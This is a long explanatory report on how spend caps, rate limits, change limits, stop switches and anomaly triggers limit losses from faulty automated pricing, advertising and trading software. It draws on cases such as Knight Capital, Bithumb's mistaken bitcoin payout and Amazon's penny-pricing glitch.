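On 6 February 2026, the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb meant to pay 249 promotion winners a total of 620,000 won, about $420. An employee entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, Digital Today reported, and the system credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins. Financial News' *Bithumb Sprayed 620,000 'Ghost Coins' with a Single Click* (2026) gives that day's closing price as $66,060, which made the bitcoins worth about $41 billion. Digital Today puts the payment at 2,000 bitcoins per winner, but 249 such payments total 498,000, so the individual amounts or the number of recipients must have varied.

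Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins but could credit customers with nearly 15 times as many, because an exchange records balances in its own database and can add an entry without moving any coins. At a parliamentary hearing reported in Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026), chief executive Lee Jae-won agreed that the system could in theory have credited 10 million. He said an upgrade had left out a step requiring several people to approve a payment, and that Bithumb had failed to set up a separate account to limit promotional payouts.

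A cap on the number alone would not have stopped Bithumb's error, because 620,000 was the correct number and only the unit was wrong. The cap had to specify the unit too. Comparing the payout with Bithumb's holdings would have stopped this error, but not a mistaken payment of 40,000 bitcoins, worth $2.6 billion. A separate account containing only the 620,000 won for the promotion would have set a much tighter limit. Two days after the error, South Korea's financial regulator ordered inspections of all the country's exchanges. The Financial Services Commission's *FSC Holds Meeting to Review Situations over Bithumb's Erroneous Payouts* (2026) calls for checks on whether exchanges compare payouts with a ledger, verify them more than once and guard against human error.

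Bithumb recovered nearly all the coins, but reports differ on how many were still missing. Financial News reported 1,788 bitcoins, worth about 13 billion won. At roughly 98 million won each, however, that many would have been worth about 175 billion won. Digital Today's figure of 125 fits the 13 billion much better, and 1,788 is probably the number customers had sold.

### A small budget for illegal goods

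Spend caps also don't restrict what a program buys, as a 2014 artwork shows. The Random Darknet Shopper, a program by the art group !Mediengruppe Bitnik, had $100 in bitcoin to spend each week. It chose one item at random from a darknet market, a hidden online marketplace where many of the goods are illegal, and had it sent to an exhibition in St. Gallen, Switzerland. According to Kunsthaus Zurich's *Refuse to be Human* (2021), it bought 12 items in its first run, so it can have spent no more than $1,200.

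One purchase was a packet of ten ecstasy pills. The Daily Dot's *Drug-buying robot arrested in Switzerland* (2015) lists the pills at $48 and a fake passport at $25, both well within the weekly budget. The public prosecutor's office seized the work the day after the exhibition closed. Three months later it returned everything except the drugs, which it destroyed, and dropped the case against the artists. According to the artists, quoted in Shepherd's *Art robot that buys MDMA released by authorities* (2015), the office reasoned that the public interest in the questions the work raised justified exhibiting the pills.

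The program worked as intended, since the artists wanted to see what random shopping on such a market would bring. A prosecutor might be less forgiving of a company whose purchasing software bought a $25 forgery. A lower budget would not have solved the problem, because illegal goods can be cheap. Keeping the program away from them would have required limits on the sellers or types of goods it could choose.

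### What a tight cap costs

Sellers often have good reasons for setting high caps. The clothing seller had spent more than $5,000 on advertising on a few days when an influencer or a popular story mentioned her clothes, and the ads had brought in sales of expensive handmade goods. A $200 cap would have protected her from Meta's fault, but it would also have limited her advertising on her best days.

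Suppose a shop normally spends $100 a day on advertising. On one day in 50, a rush of customers would let it earn an extra $1,000 in profit if it could spend up to $2,000. A $200 cap gives up that profit, which averages $20 a day. With a $2,000 cap, a fault that uses up the budget loses the shop $1,800 more than it would with the $200 cap. If that happens once in 1,000 days, the extra loss averages $1.80 a day. On these figures, the $2,000 cap is better unless such faults occur more than once every 90 days. A small firm that could not survive one $2,000 loss might still prefer the $200 cap.

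There is often room between the two. The clothing seller's $10,000 budget was almost twice what she is known to have needed. A $6,000 budget would have covered a day like her past rushes and, with Meta's 25% margin for overspending, limited the loss to $7,500 instead of $12,500.

A cap over a longer period can leave a business with no advertising for part of that period. Google stops a campaign once it reaches its monthly limit and restarts it on the first of the next month, according to Google's *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*. A campaign that spent twice its budget every day from the first would stop running around the 16th. DoorDash's advertisers had a similar problem, because late charges came out of their monthly budgets. Garg and colleagues call the days without ads at the end of the month a blackout.

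A cap can also leave a company paying for work that an AI agent never finishes. If a coding job needs $40 and the agent stops at $30, the company may have spent $30 on a program that does not run. Saving the work at regular intervals lets the agent resume, but someone still has to decide whether to approve another $10. Maxio's employees can ask for that approval, so the company can keep their limits low as long as somebody is there to answer.

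## Rate limits, change limits and stop switches

A $6,000 spend cap limits total spending but not how quickly the money is spent, which could be over a month or within minutes. Rate limits and change limits slow the loss and give people time to react. A change limit restricts how far a price, bid or budget can move in one step. Neither kind of limit ends a fault, so the owner also needs a reliable way to stop the software.

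### The token bucket

Amazon, Google and the AI company Anthropic all limit how often outside programs can send them requests, using a method called the token bucket. Each program has a bucket that gains tokens at a fixed rate until it is full. Each request uses one token, and a program whose bucket is empty has to wait.

In an example from Amazon's *Usage Plans and Rate Limits*, the bucket holds two tokens and gains one every second. A program sends two requests a tenth of a second apart, which empties the bucket. Amazon rejects a third request a tenth of a second later. Once a new token arrives, the program can send one more. If it then sends nothing, the bucket fills to two tokens and stops there, so a quiet night does not build up an allowance for thousands of requests in the morning. The general limit is

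**most actions in a period = size of bucket + refill rate × length of period**

Amazon's example therefore allows at most 62 requests in a minute. The bucket's size limits how large a sudden burst can be, and the refill rate limits the number of requests over a long period.

The method also works for money, if each token represents a dollar. Chainlink, whose software transfers cryptocurrency between blockchains, uses token buckets to limit how much value can move. Chainlink's *How Rate Limits Work* says that the system rejects a transfer if the bucket does not hold enough to cover it. An older page, Chainlink's *CCIP Supported Networks Mainnet*, lists a bucket of $1 million that refills at $277 a second, or almost $1 million an hour. A thief could move about $2 million in the first hour and about $1 million in each hour after that. Hyperlane's *Rate limited ISM* describes a similar limit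 and says that an attacker can take no more than the bucket's capacity before it empties. If the bucket refills, its capacity limits only a sudden theft, and the total loss depends on how soon someone notices.

The furniture shop from the earlier example normally spends $20 an hour on advertising. Suppose it has a $60 bucket that refills at $30 an hour. When the fault raises spending to $500 an hour, the bucket is empty in about eight minutes, and the campaign can then spend only $30 an hour. Over the eleven hours before the campaign stops, the loss is at most

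**$60 + ($30 × 11) = $390**

instead of $5,500. But the same bucket would allow more than $21,000 of spending in a month, so the shop still needs a spend cap. Anthropic's *Rate limits* combines the two for companies that build on its Claude models. Its standard monthly spend caps run from $500 to $200,000, and a customer can set a lower one.

### Limits that count requests

Most rate limits that platforms publish count requests, not money, because they are meant to protect the platform's computers. Google's *Rate limits* explains that the limits keep one user from overloading the servers and disrupting service for others. According to Google, a single request to its advertising system can contain up to 10,000 changes, so one request could double 10,000 bids. Google also limits the number of changes per minute, but not the size of each change.

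Amazon lets sellers' software upload files of updates, called feeds. Amazon's *Feeds API Rate Limits* gives a limit of 15 feeds in a burst and then about one every two minutes, which allows around 45 in the first hour. However, one feed can carry many updates, and Amazon advises programs that keep reaching the limit to do more with each request. A repricer that follows this advice can publish just as many wrong prices with fewer feeds.

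Amazon usually gives each combination of program and seller its own bucket, so a second program working for the same seller gets a second allowance. If the furniture shop gave ten AI agents a $60 bucket each, they could spend $600 at once and another $300 an hour. To limit its total loss, the shop would have to make all ten draw on one bucket.

A rate limit also tends to delay instructions without cancelling them. Google recommends that a program wait two seconds before retrying a failed request, then four, then eight, and suggests holding waiting requests in a queue. Suppose a faulty repricer puts 3,600 price changes into a queue that sends one a second. If the owner's correction joins the end, it waits an hour while the wrong prices go out. Corrections therefore need a way to skip the queue.

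### How far a price or bid may move

Google's Enhanced CPC tool, which adjusted bids that advertisers had set by hand, once had a change limit. It could raise a bid by no more than 30%, after any adjustments the advertiser had made, according to Google's *AdWords improvements for Enhanced CPC* (2017). Google began removing the limit in June 2017 to win more clicks likely to lead to a sale. The tool was still designed to keep the average cost of a click below the advertiser's maximum, but individual bids could exceed it. Google later withdrew the tool from search and display campaigns, and existing campaigns could use it only until March 2025, according to Google's *About Enhanced CPC (ECPC)*.

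Google measured the 30% limit from the advertiser's own bid. The tool could raise a $1 bid to $1.30, but could not then raise the $1.30 by another 30%. If a limit is measured from the previous price instead, each increase raises the limit for the next, and the price can still climb indefinitely.

In the two booksellers' loop, bordeebook's price had no limit and rose by almost 27% a day. The table compares two limits, starting from bordeebook's ordinary price of $134.97. One caps increases at 10% a day, and the other keeps the price within 50% of the last price a person approved.

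| Days | No limit | Rises of at most 10% a day | At most 50% above the approved price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $135 | $135 | $135 |
| 10 | $1,455 | $350 | $202 |
| 20 | $15,700 | $908 | $202 |
| 41 | $2.3 million | $6,720 | $202 |

With the 10% limit, the price would have multiplied by 2.6 after ten days instead of 10.8. It would have taken 102 days instead of 41 to reach the $2.2 million that Eisen first saw. Both sellers apparently overlooked the climb for 41 days, so the extra two months might not have helped. Only one seller would have needed the limit, because the other's price would have followed.

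The limit must also cover a period of time, not just a single change. A repricer that can change a price every 20 minutes can make 72 changes a day. Raising the price by 10% each time would multiply it by more than 950.

A daily limit would have been far more valuable when prices were falling. If RepricerExpress's customers had been able to limit price cuts to 10% a day, through a check the faulty software could not bypass, the £12.99 board game could have fallen to £11.69 that evening but not to 99p.

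A change limit can also delay a necessary correction. Profnath's price fell from about $18.65 million to $106.23 in one step. With cuts limited to 10% a day, the same fall would have taken 115 days. An item listed by mistake at 1p would need 76 daily rises of 10% to return to £12.99, and the shop would lose money on sales in the meantime. The limit also slows ordinary price changes. If a supplier raised prices by 40%, a shop would need four days to match the increase.

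The software can limit only changes in the dangerous direction, which is upwards for a bid or budget and mainly downwards for a selling price. It should also let a person restore an earlier approved value in one step.

Meta limits how often a budget can change but not the size of each change. Meta's *Marketing API Rate Limiting*, updated in August 2026, allows four budget changes an hour for each ad set. A program that doubled a $100 daily budget four times would reach $1,600 without breaking the rule. If the owner then tried to correct the budget within the same hour, Meta would block budget changes to that ad set for an hour. Pausing the ad set should still work, because the rule covers only its budgets. Meta also allows only ten changes a day to an account's spending limit, so a program that used all ten could leave the owner unable to lower the limit until the next day.

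These limits mainly help Meta's ad system run smoothly. Meta separately advises advertisers to change bids or budgets at most two or three times a day, because its software needs time to find the best bid again after each change.

### What a stop switch has to stop

Suppose a repricer has calculated 500 wrong prices, sent 200 of them to a marketplace and put the other 300 in a queue. Closing the program that calculates prices does not stop the queue, and the software will also resend any of the 200 that failed to arrive. A stop switch has to block new instructions, empty the queue and cancel the retries, or old instructions may go out after a restart. Withdrawing the software's permission to change the marketplace account blocks new, queued and retried instructions at once, but someone must still clear the queue before restoring that permission.

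A program may treat a deliberate stop as a temporary fault and keep retrying. When a company reaches its monthly cap, Anthropic's system returns the same type of error as when requests arrive too quickly. Waiting a few seconds is enough if requests were too fast, but after the cap is reached, retries fail until access resumes. Those failures are harmless, but retrying a purchase can be expensive because if the order succeeded and the confirmation was lost, the program may buy the same thing twice.

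Anyone who sees the damage should be able to press the stop switch, even if restarting requires someone more senior. If the furniture shop's advertising earns $20 an hour in profit and a fault costs $500 an hour, pausing for an hour to investigate is worthwhile if the chance of a fault is above about 4% ($20 ÷ $520). The delay while an employee wakes the owner for permission may cost more than a false alarm. When staff shut down 6pm.com, the site made no sales while it was closed, but they stopped the losses without first having to work out which prices were wrong.

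The switch also has to leave the system in a safe state. On Amazon's German seller site, an Amazon employee explained that pausing a pricing rule leaves each price at the value the repricer last set, and that a pause, like a rule change, can take up to an hour. A seller who pauses a rule because it has cut a price to 50p will therefore keep selling at 50p. In another post, Amazon staff wrote that after a seller stops the tool, the listing shows the price the seller last set. The two posts may describe different functions, pausing and stopping, but a seller in an emergency should check the actual prices.

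Financial regulators have written much more detailed requirements. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately. A firm must know which algorithm and which trader or client is behind each order, and must have a plan for the orders and investments that remain after a shutdown. The regulation also requires a limit on how many times a strategy can repeat, after which the system switches itself off until a designated employee turns it back on. This gives a person a chance to check the system before it resumes, whereas a token bucket lets a faulty program continue slowly.

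Britain kept a version of these rules, including the stop switch, after leaving the EU, according to the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. Another law firm, CMS, reports that when Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed trading firms, it found that most understood their obligations but that compliance varied significantly.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

The best-documented failure to stop a runaway program happened at Knight Capital, an American brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold shares uncontrollably for about 45 minutes. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), described the sequence of events in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

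The fault was in a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The program still contained Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to stop sending orders once it had bought or sold enough shares. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the code on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. When trading opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because its counter no longer worked. Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares and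 sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Getting out of these positions cost Knight more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute of the fault. The total loss was about 46 times the higher estimate for the Google trainee's yellow rectangle, which lasted equally long.

An internal system at Knight began emailing staff at about 8:01 a.m., before the market opened at 9:30. It sent 97 emails that mentioned the program and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

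Once trading began, senior staff saw a large position building up, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the cause while the program kept trading. Trying to fix the fault, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and Power Peg then started on those servers too. If they had disconnected the program first, the wrong diagnosis would not have caused more trades.

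Several limits existed but did not stop the orders. The account where the unwanted shares collected had a $2 million limit, but it was not connected to any system that could block trading. At the average pace that morning, Knight's positions grew by $2 million in less than a second. Staff monitored positions on a screen that did not show the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. A separate price control did not apply to the 212 orders because they arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction.

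### The check before the order leaves

Knight's failure violated a rule that was already in force. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. Before then, some brokers let customers send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule requires a broker to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits, or appear to be mistakes, before they reach the market. With limited exceptions, the broker must control these checks itself. It must also review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

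The SEC's reason for checking in advance was speed. Its example is a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If people take two minutes to notice, the program has sent

**1,000 × 120 × 300 × $20 = $720 million**

worth of orders. An alarm after the trades would come too late, however quickly staff responded.

The SEC applied the rule in its order against Knight, finding that the firm needed a control immediately before orders left it. Knight's existing checks came before the program that failed, so a trading order could pass all of them and then turn into thousands of orders at the last stage. The SEC suggested comparing the orders coming out of the program with those going in. Knight also had to connect its capital limits to the software so that reaching one would automatically stop new orders.

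Knight agreed to pay $12 million, less than 3% of what the fault cost, in the first enforcement action under the rule, according to SEC (2013). The rule had applied for about a year when the fault occurred, and Knight's own assessment had concluded that the firm complied. Staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without asking what would happen if the order-sending program failed. Knight had also lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk used test data in the real market. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether other systems could send mistaken orders.

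### What carries over to advertising and retail

No comparable rule requires an advertiser or a shop to check its software's actions before they take effect, but a shop can add such a check at little cost. A small separate program between the repricer and the marketplace can compare every new price with the product's cost and the previous day's price, and block any that look wrong. This check has to be the last step before prices reach the marketplace. RepricerExpress's minimum prices failed in much the same way as Knight's earlier checks, because wrong prices still reached Amazon.

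The checks should also count money that has been committed but not yet spent. Knight's position limits did not count orders it had sent but not completed. The European regulation requires firms to count every order as soon as they send it. Pinterest similarly counts the estimated cost of ads already on people's screens against an advertising budget.

Advertisers have less control than shops because the bidding happens inside the platform. They can set budgets and bid limits or pause a campaign, but they cannot inspect each bid before it enters an auction. Only the platform can do that, and it earns money from the spending that such a check would block. A broker has a stronger reason to be careful because it is legally responsible for every trade made under its identifier.

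Advertisers have less to clean up after stopping than Knight did. When Knight stopped, it still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, and closing them was expensive. A paused advertising campaign leaves only a few late clicks to pay for, so an advertiser can reasonably stop on much weaker evidence of a problem. A shop is somewhere in between, because after stopping its repricer it still has to correct wrong prices and deal with the orders it has accepted.

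## Anomaly triggers: noticing a failure in time

Staff at 6pm.com took six hours to notice the $49.95 prices and shut the site down as soon as they did. An anomaly trigger, which warns a person or halts the software when a number leaves its normal range, can shorten that delay.

### Choosing a threshold

Whoever sets up a trigger has to choose what to measure, such as a price compared with a reference price, the CPM, spending per hour or orders per minute. The normal range usually comes from past records for the same hour and weekday, because a shop that spends $20 an hour on Tuesday afternoons may spend $5 an hour at night.

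Take the furniture shop again. Between 2 p.m. and 3 p.m. on the last five Tuesdays, it spent $16, $24, $20, $16 and $24 on advertising. The average is $20, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average, is $4. A common rule sets the limit three standard deviations above the average:

**threshold = $20 + (3 × $4) = $32**

A ratio rule ignores the spread and uses a multiple of the average, such as two:

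**threshold = 2 × $20 = $40**

The fault that raised spending to $500 an hour would exceed both limits, but one that raised it to $35 would exceed only the first. In a shop with the same average but more erratic spending, with a standard deviation of $12, the first limit would be $56. The ratio rule would then be stricter, and it would set off false alarms on many ordinary afternoons.

Old failures left in the records can raise the limit under either rule. If the shop had spent $500 in that hour on the last of the five Tuesdays, the average would be about $115 and the standard deviation about $215. The first limit would rise to roughly $761, so the same fault could happen again without an alarm. The ratio rule's limit would be $230, which would still catch it. Using the median avoids most of this problem, because it would still be $20.

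### Ninety-six false alarms a day

A seller with 10,000 items who checks each price every 15 minutes makes 960,000 checks a day. If one check in 10,000 raises a false alarm, the seller gets 96 false alarms a day. The three-standard-deviation rule would raise about 1,300 a day even if prices followed a bell curve, because about one value in 741 would exceed the limit by chance. Real prices and spending usually have more extreme values than a bell curve predicts.

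If this seller has one real failure every 1,000 days, staff will receive about 96,000 false alarms for each real one and will probably stop reading the alerts. In *Potential High Pricing Error*, a thread on Amazon's seller forum, a bookseller writes that Amazon disables thousands of their listings over supposed price errors and that "we just don't do anything anymore about deactivated listings". Knight Capital's staff also paid no attention to the 97 emails about Power Peg.

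A trigger could wait until two checks in a row are abnormal. This would cut false alarms to about one every 104 days if the checks were independent, but they aren't, because a price that looks odd at 9:00 usually still looks odd at 9:15. Waiting for the second check also lets a real fault continue for another 15 minutes.

Counting abnormal items works better against faults that affect a whole shop. In each round of 10,000 checks, the seller should expect about one false alarm. Ten or more in the same round would happen by chance only about once in 250 years, again assuming that the items are independent. The seller could put single alarms on a list to read once a day, and have the software wake someone only when at least ten items go wrong together. A fault like RepricerExpress's would reach that number almost at once, but the fly book was a single listing, so its alarm would wait for the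 daily reading.

### Busy days and slow drift

The rise in spending on Black Friday can look like a fault. Suppose a shop spends $100 on advertising on an ordinary Friday and makes 20 sales, then spends $400 on Black Friday and makes 80. A trigger set at three times normal spending would fire. Raising the limit to five times normal for the week would prevent that, but would also let a real fault quadruple spending unnoticed.

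Cost per sale separates the two cases. It is $5 on both days, but if a fault drove spending to $400 and only four sales came in, it would be $100. Sales arrive later than clicks, though, so cost per sale can look alarming early on a good day.

Busy days can also distort the baseline for the weeks that follow. Amazon leaves promotions during peak events such as Prime Day out of the "Typical Price" it shows customers next to a discount. A shop can likewise leave peak days out of its own baseline and compare each Black Friday with the previous year's.

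Slow changes cause the opposite problem. If a price rises by 1% a day, it stays only about 16% above its average for the previous 30 days, because the average rises too. A trigger set at 50% above that average would never fire, even though the price would be almost 38 times higher after a year. A 50% limit on daily increases would also have missed the fly book, whose price rose by 27% a day until it reached $23.7 million.

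A fixed baseline, such as the last price a person approved, catches this kind of drift, but it goes out of date. In the forum thread *'Potential' High Pricing Error*, a seller complains that Amazon's reference prices were often set years ago and don't account for inflation. A seller could use both baselines, with a tight limit on the moving one and a looser limit on the fixed one.

### What the platforms' own tools do

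Amazon's *Price Adjustment Automation Workflows Guide* lists several references that Amazon compares with sellers' prices: the Featured Offer's price, prices at outside competitors, the average selling price over 60 days, and the highest price Amazon itself charged in the last 14 days. An out-of-print book that nobody has bought for two months presumably has no such average, so the goods most prone to price spirals may have the weakest baseline.

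When its software suspects a pricing error, Amazon notifies the seller and, in "more serious cases", may deactivate the listing, which takes the offer off sale. Amazon says it monitors prices regularly but gives no interval. A notice that a seller reproduces in *What does this mean?* gives three examples of errors: a price below the seller's own minimum, one above the seller's maximum, and one far above recent prices on or off Amazon. It does not mention prices far below recent ones, though Amazon has blocked other sellers' listings for that too. A seller who worries about penny prices should therefore enter a minimum with Amazon itself. According to *Potential pricing errors*, a help page from the software company Repricer.com, Amazon then deactivates the listing right away if it receives a lower price.

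This limit would have worked even when RepricerExpress's own minimum failed, but in December 2014 sellers could still opt out of all of Amazon's price-error rules. EcommerceBytes reported that in the week before the failure, Amazon had told British sellers it would end the opt-out on 14 January 2015. After the failure, RepricerExpress's chief executive urged sellers to keep Amazon's pricing alerts on, which suggests that some of his customers had turned them off.

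Google offers advertisers a ready-made script, *Account Anomaly Detector*, that adds up the day's clicks, impressions, sales and cost so far and compares them with the average for the same hours on, for example, the previous 26 Tuesdays. The advertiser chooses the ratios that count as abnormal. Google recommends running the script every hour, but the data can be three hours late, so a run at 7 p.m. covers the day only up to 4 p.m. When the script finds an anomaly, it sends an email but doesn't pause any ads.

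The furniture shop's fault began at 1 a.m. The bad spending would first appear in the script's 5 a.m. run, which would show $520 for the first two hours of the day instead of $40. By then the shop would have lost $2,000, but the email would arrive six hours before the owner looked at the account. Bogus purchases were the first sign of trouble, but the script would not have flagged them because it checks only whether sales are too low.

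Daily totals also hide faults that start late in the day. One of Obvi's Meta campaigns, which usually spent $280 an hour, spent $6,000 in one hour. If this happened on Google at 8 p.m. after a normal day, the day's spending would rise to $11,600, compared with the usual $5,880. That is slightly less than double, so a script set to alert at twice the average would not send an email, even though the hour's spending was 21 times normal.

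The script sends only one email a day for each type of alert. A harmless cost alert in the morning therefore suppresses any later cost alert that day, even one caused by a real fault, unless somebody resets it. The code also divides past spending by the number of weeks the advertiser entered, even if the account is newer. With the setting at 26 weeks, a 13-week-old account would seem to spend twice its average every day. A support adviser told Pichchuka (2025) that Google has withdrawn a version that covered several accounts at once, so an agency has to install the script separately for each client.

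Meta's *Schedule-based rules* (2020) describes rules that can pause advertisements as well as email the people responsible. They run daily, hourly or every half hour. Meta's *Trigger based ad rules* (2026) describes a faster kind that runs whenever the relevant data change. For spending and results, 99% of updates arrive within about seven and a half minutes. These faster rules are available only through Meta's programming interface, so a small shop that manages its advertising on Meta's website cannot use them.

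One of Meta's example rules pauses an advertisement that has reached more than 5,000 people if its cost per purchase has been over $10 during the last three days. Another sends a notification when someone raises a daily budget above a chosen amount, so a typing error can be caught before it costs anything. The advertiser has to set these limits, because the rules use fixed numbers and do not estimate a normal range. A rule of the first type acts only when its condition becomes true. If somebody restarts the advertisement while the cost is still too high, the rule will not pause it again until the cost falls below the limit and rises above it again.

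### How soon a trigger would have fired

The table applies the most useful signal to each of the main failures. The times are the earliest possible, assuming the data arrived without delay.

| Failure | Signal | Earliest alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly book | Price more than double its ordinary level | Third day of the climb | Climbed for about 51 days, if the pace was constant |
| RepricerExpress | Price far below the item's usual price | Before the first wrong price went out | New prices were wrong for about an hour |
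| 6pm.com | Many prices below cost at once | Just after midnight | Staff noticed at about 6 a.m. |
| Knight Capital | Far more orders going out than coming in | Within seconds | Trading continued for about 45 minutes |
| Google's yellow rectangle | A $25 offer for space worth $2 to $4 | Before the order ran | Ran for about 45 minutes |
| Meta, April 2023 | Spending per hour | Within the first hour | Many advertisers found out later that morning |
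| Meta, February 2024 | CPM of $250 instead of less than $28 | As soon as the first costs appeared | One agency noticed after a couple of hours |

A trigger can catch a wrong price, or an absurd bid like the Google trainee's, before it costs anything. But when a platform's own bidding software fails, the first sign an advertiser sees is the spending.

CPM would have been a poor anomaly trigger in April 2023. Some advertisers reported CPMs three to six times the previous day's (Gülen, 2023, *Facebook ad system glitch results in overspend*). But CPM doubled for only about 36% of the companies Varos tracked, so a trigger set at twice the normal CPM would have missed nearly two-thirds of them. In Meta's later early-morning failures, CPM fell. Hourly spending rose both in April 2023 and in the later failures.

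Late data can make the right signal useless. One shop lost its $13,000 budget in three hours that Sunday. A delay of seven and a half minutes would have cost it about $540. A three-hour delay, like the one Google's script allows for, would have cost it the whole budget.

Anomaly triggers would have helped Uber and Zillow less. Uber's fares also surge on ordinary busy nights, so high fares alone would not have signaled a failure. Zillow's managers kept buying houses even after its results had gone outside the permitted range.

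### The night of the Christmas party

The staff of Go2Games were at their Christmas party when RepricerExpress failed at about 7 p.m. on a Friday. Jess Wright of Go2Games said in Business Insider's *Amazon's Penny Pricing Glitch Nearly Ruined This Company* that they "didn't catch it right away". People were posting links to the bargains across the web. Once the staff found out, they worked through the weekend to limit the damage, but Amazon's warehouses automatically shipped 220 of the orders that Saturday and Sunday.

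Those orders cost the company about £11,000. Wright said the company would have lost well over £350,000, on sales of £262, if all the orders had gone through. By the company's figures, cancellations prevented about 97% of the possible loss.

Even an immediate alert might not have helped much. An email at 7:01 would have gone to people at a party, and one of them would still have had to leave, find a computer and work out what was wrong. If the orders arrived evenly over the hour, each minute added more than £5,800 to the potential loss, and software that automatically took the listings off sale after five minutes would have limited it to about £29,000.

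Five minutes may still be too long. In the forum thread *Bots Exploit 1-Minute Pricing Error*, sellers discuss a complaint that buyers took advantage of a pricing mistake that lasted one minute. One seller doubts that bots were responsible and points out that communities of bargain hunters watch Amazon around the clock. Either way, a seller is much safer checking a price before publishing it than looking for errors every 15 minutes.

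### What automatic halting costs

Automatic halting also acts on false alarms. In the forum thread *Listing deactivated 3 times in 30 days for same pricing health reason*, a seller reports that Amazon's software blocked the same listing three times in a month. Each time, Amazon agreed that the price followed its rules and restored the listing, but this took five days, so the item was off sale for half the month. These figures come from the seller, but the same complaint is common on the forum.

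How quickly staff reverse a wrong block can matter more than how often one occurs. If the seller with 10,000 items had 96 wrongly blocked each day, and each stayed blocked for five days, 480 items would be off sale at any one time, nearly 5% of the shop. If staff restored each item within an hour, only four would be off sale at a time.

Some blocks that sellers call mistakes may be what Amazon intended. The notice in *What does this mean?* was about yarn priced at $10, and another seller found the same yarn at Walmart for $3.77. Amazon checks for prices that are high compared with other shops, as well as for typing errors, and it competes with many of the sellers it checks. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt (2025), objected that Amazon set its price limits at its own discretion and did not make them transparent to sellers.

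In February 2026 the authority banned the checks on high prices except in cases such as price gouging, and ordered Amazon to pay about €59 million. In those cases, Amazon must tell the seller which item it restricted and when, which price triggered the check, and what the threshold was, according to PPC Land's *Germany bans Amazon from controlling third party seller prices on marketplace* (2026). With that information, a seller could recognise a false alarm in minutes. The three checks listed in Linklaters' *Amazon’s price control scheme prohibited* all concern prices that are too high, so the ban does not seem to affect protection against penny prices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice has scheduled a hearing for 26 January 2027, according to Schebitz's *BGH verhandelt über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon* (2026).

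A seller's own trigger can be less disruptive than Amazon's. If it runs before publication, it can reject a suspicious price and keep the previous one, so a false alarm leaves the item on sale at a slightly outdated price. Similarly, an advertiser's trigger can cut a campaign to its normal hourly spending instead of pausing it. At the furniture shop, that would reduce the loss from $500 an hour to $20 an hour until the owner woke up, and a false alarm would lose only the extra sales from an unusually good night.

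## Who pays afterwards: refunds, cancelled orders and mistaken sales

Some money has usually gone by the time a shop stops a fault, however quickly it acts. Recovery, the last term in the loss formula, depends on the contract and bargaining power, and the side already holding the money has an advantage.

### Meta's refunds

Nine days after the fault that used up advertisers' budgets in April 2023, Meta announced that "some ad accounts will be getting compensation". The first refunds arrived on 12 May, according to a Bloomberg report quoted by Search Engine Land. The amounts were uneven, and Meta did not explain how it calculated them. Several agencies told Bloomberg that companies that spent heavily or had personal contacts at Meta had been more likely to get money back in the past. Pixel Envy's *Yet Another Bug in Facebook Ads* quotes an agency's head of media buying, who had heard only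 "radio silence".

Six agency executives told AdExchanger that advertisers could expect refunds of about half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more advertising. Meta did not alert the affected accounts, so advertisers had to learn of the fault themselves and apply for a refund, with records going back weeks to show that the day's results were abnormal. Agencies with a contact at Meta could ask what evidence to send.

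The clothing seller who lost $12,500 had no advertising agency. She sent Meta a short refund request stating her loss, and Meta rejected it within days. She suspected she had supplied too little evidence. Meta also stressed that spending had stayed within its permitted margin, so her high budget may have weakened her claim as well as exposing her to the loss.

At the rates the agencies expected, she would have received $6,250 to $8,333 in credit. If she normally spent $100 a day on advertising, it would have taken her 62 to 83 days to use it. Meanwhile, she was borrowing to cover a $12,000 shortfall.

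Agencies and sellers complained that large advertisers fared better, and Meta published no figures that could be used to check this. The complaint is plausible, because a company with a contact at Meta could at least challenge a refusal.

### When Google owed the money

Google agreed to pay the publishers that showed its yellow rectangle ad in 2018. According to AdExchanger, they had feared an unusually large deduction because Google regularly took back money for invalid traffic, such as visits by bots, without saying which ads were involved. Some publishers and exchanges had each carried more than $100,000 worth of the yellow ad.

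Google's promise was welcome, but Google was in a very different position from Meta. Its own staff had placed the order and the publishers had shown the ad as requested, so Google owed them the money. It also needed the publishers' space for its other customers. Meta had already charged its advertisers and had to decide how much to give back.

### The penny orders

Most sellers hit by the RepricerExpress fault avoided the worst losses because Amazon cancelled the "vast majority" of the orders, according to RepricerExpress's chief executive, quoted in *Amazon merchants at risk following 1p computer glitch* (Bold, 2014). He also said that Amazon would not penalise the sellers' accounts.

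Sellers could seldom recover goods that had already shipped. Judith Blackford of Kiddymania said that Amazon kept shipping orders after she had asked it to cancel them, and charged her "horrendous fees" for shipping them. A seller could therefore lose the goods and also pay for delivery on a 1p sale. Go2Games lost about £49 on each of the 220 orders that Amazon shipped for it, too little to justify suing a customer.

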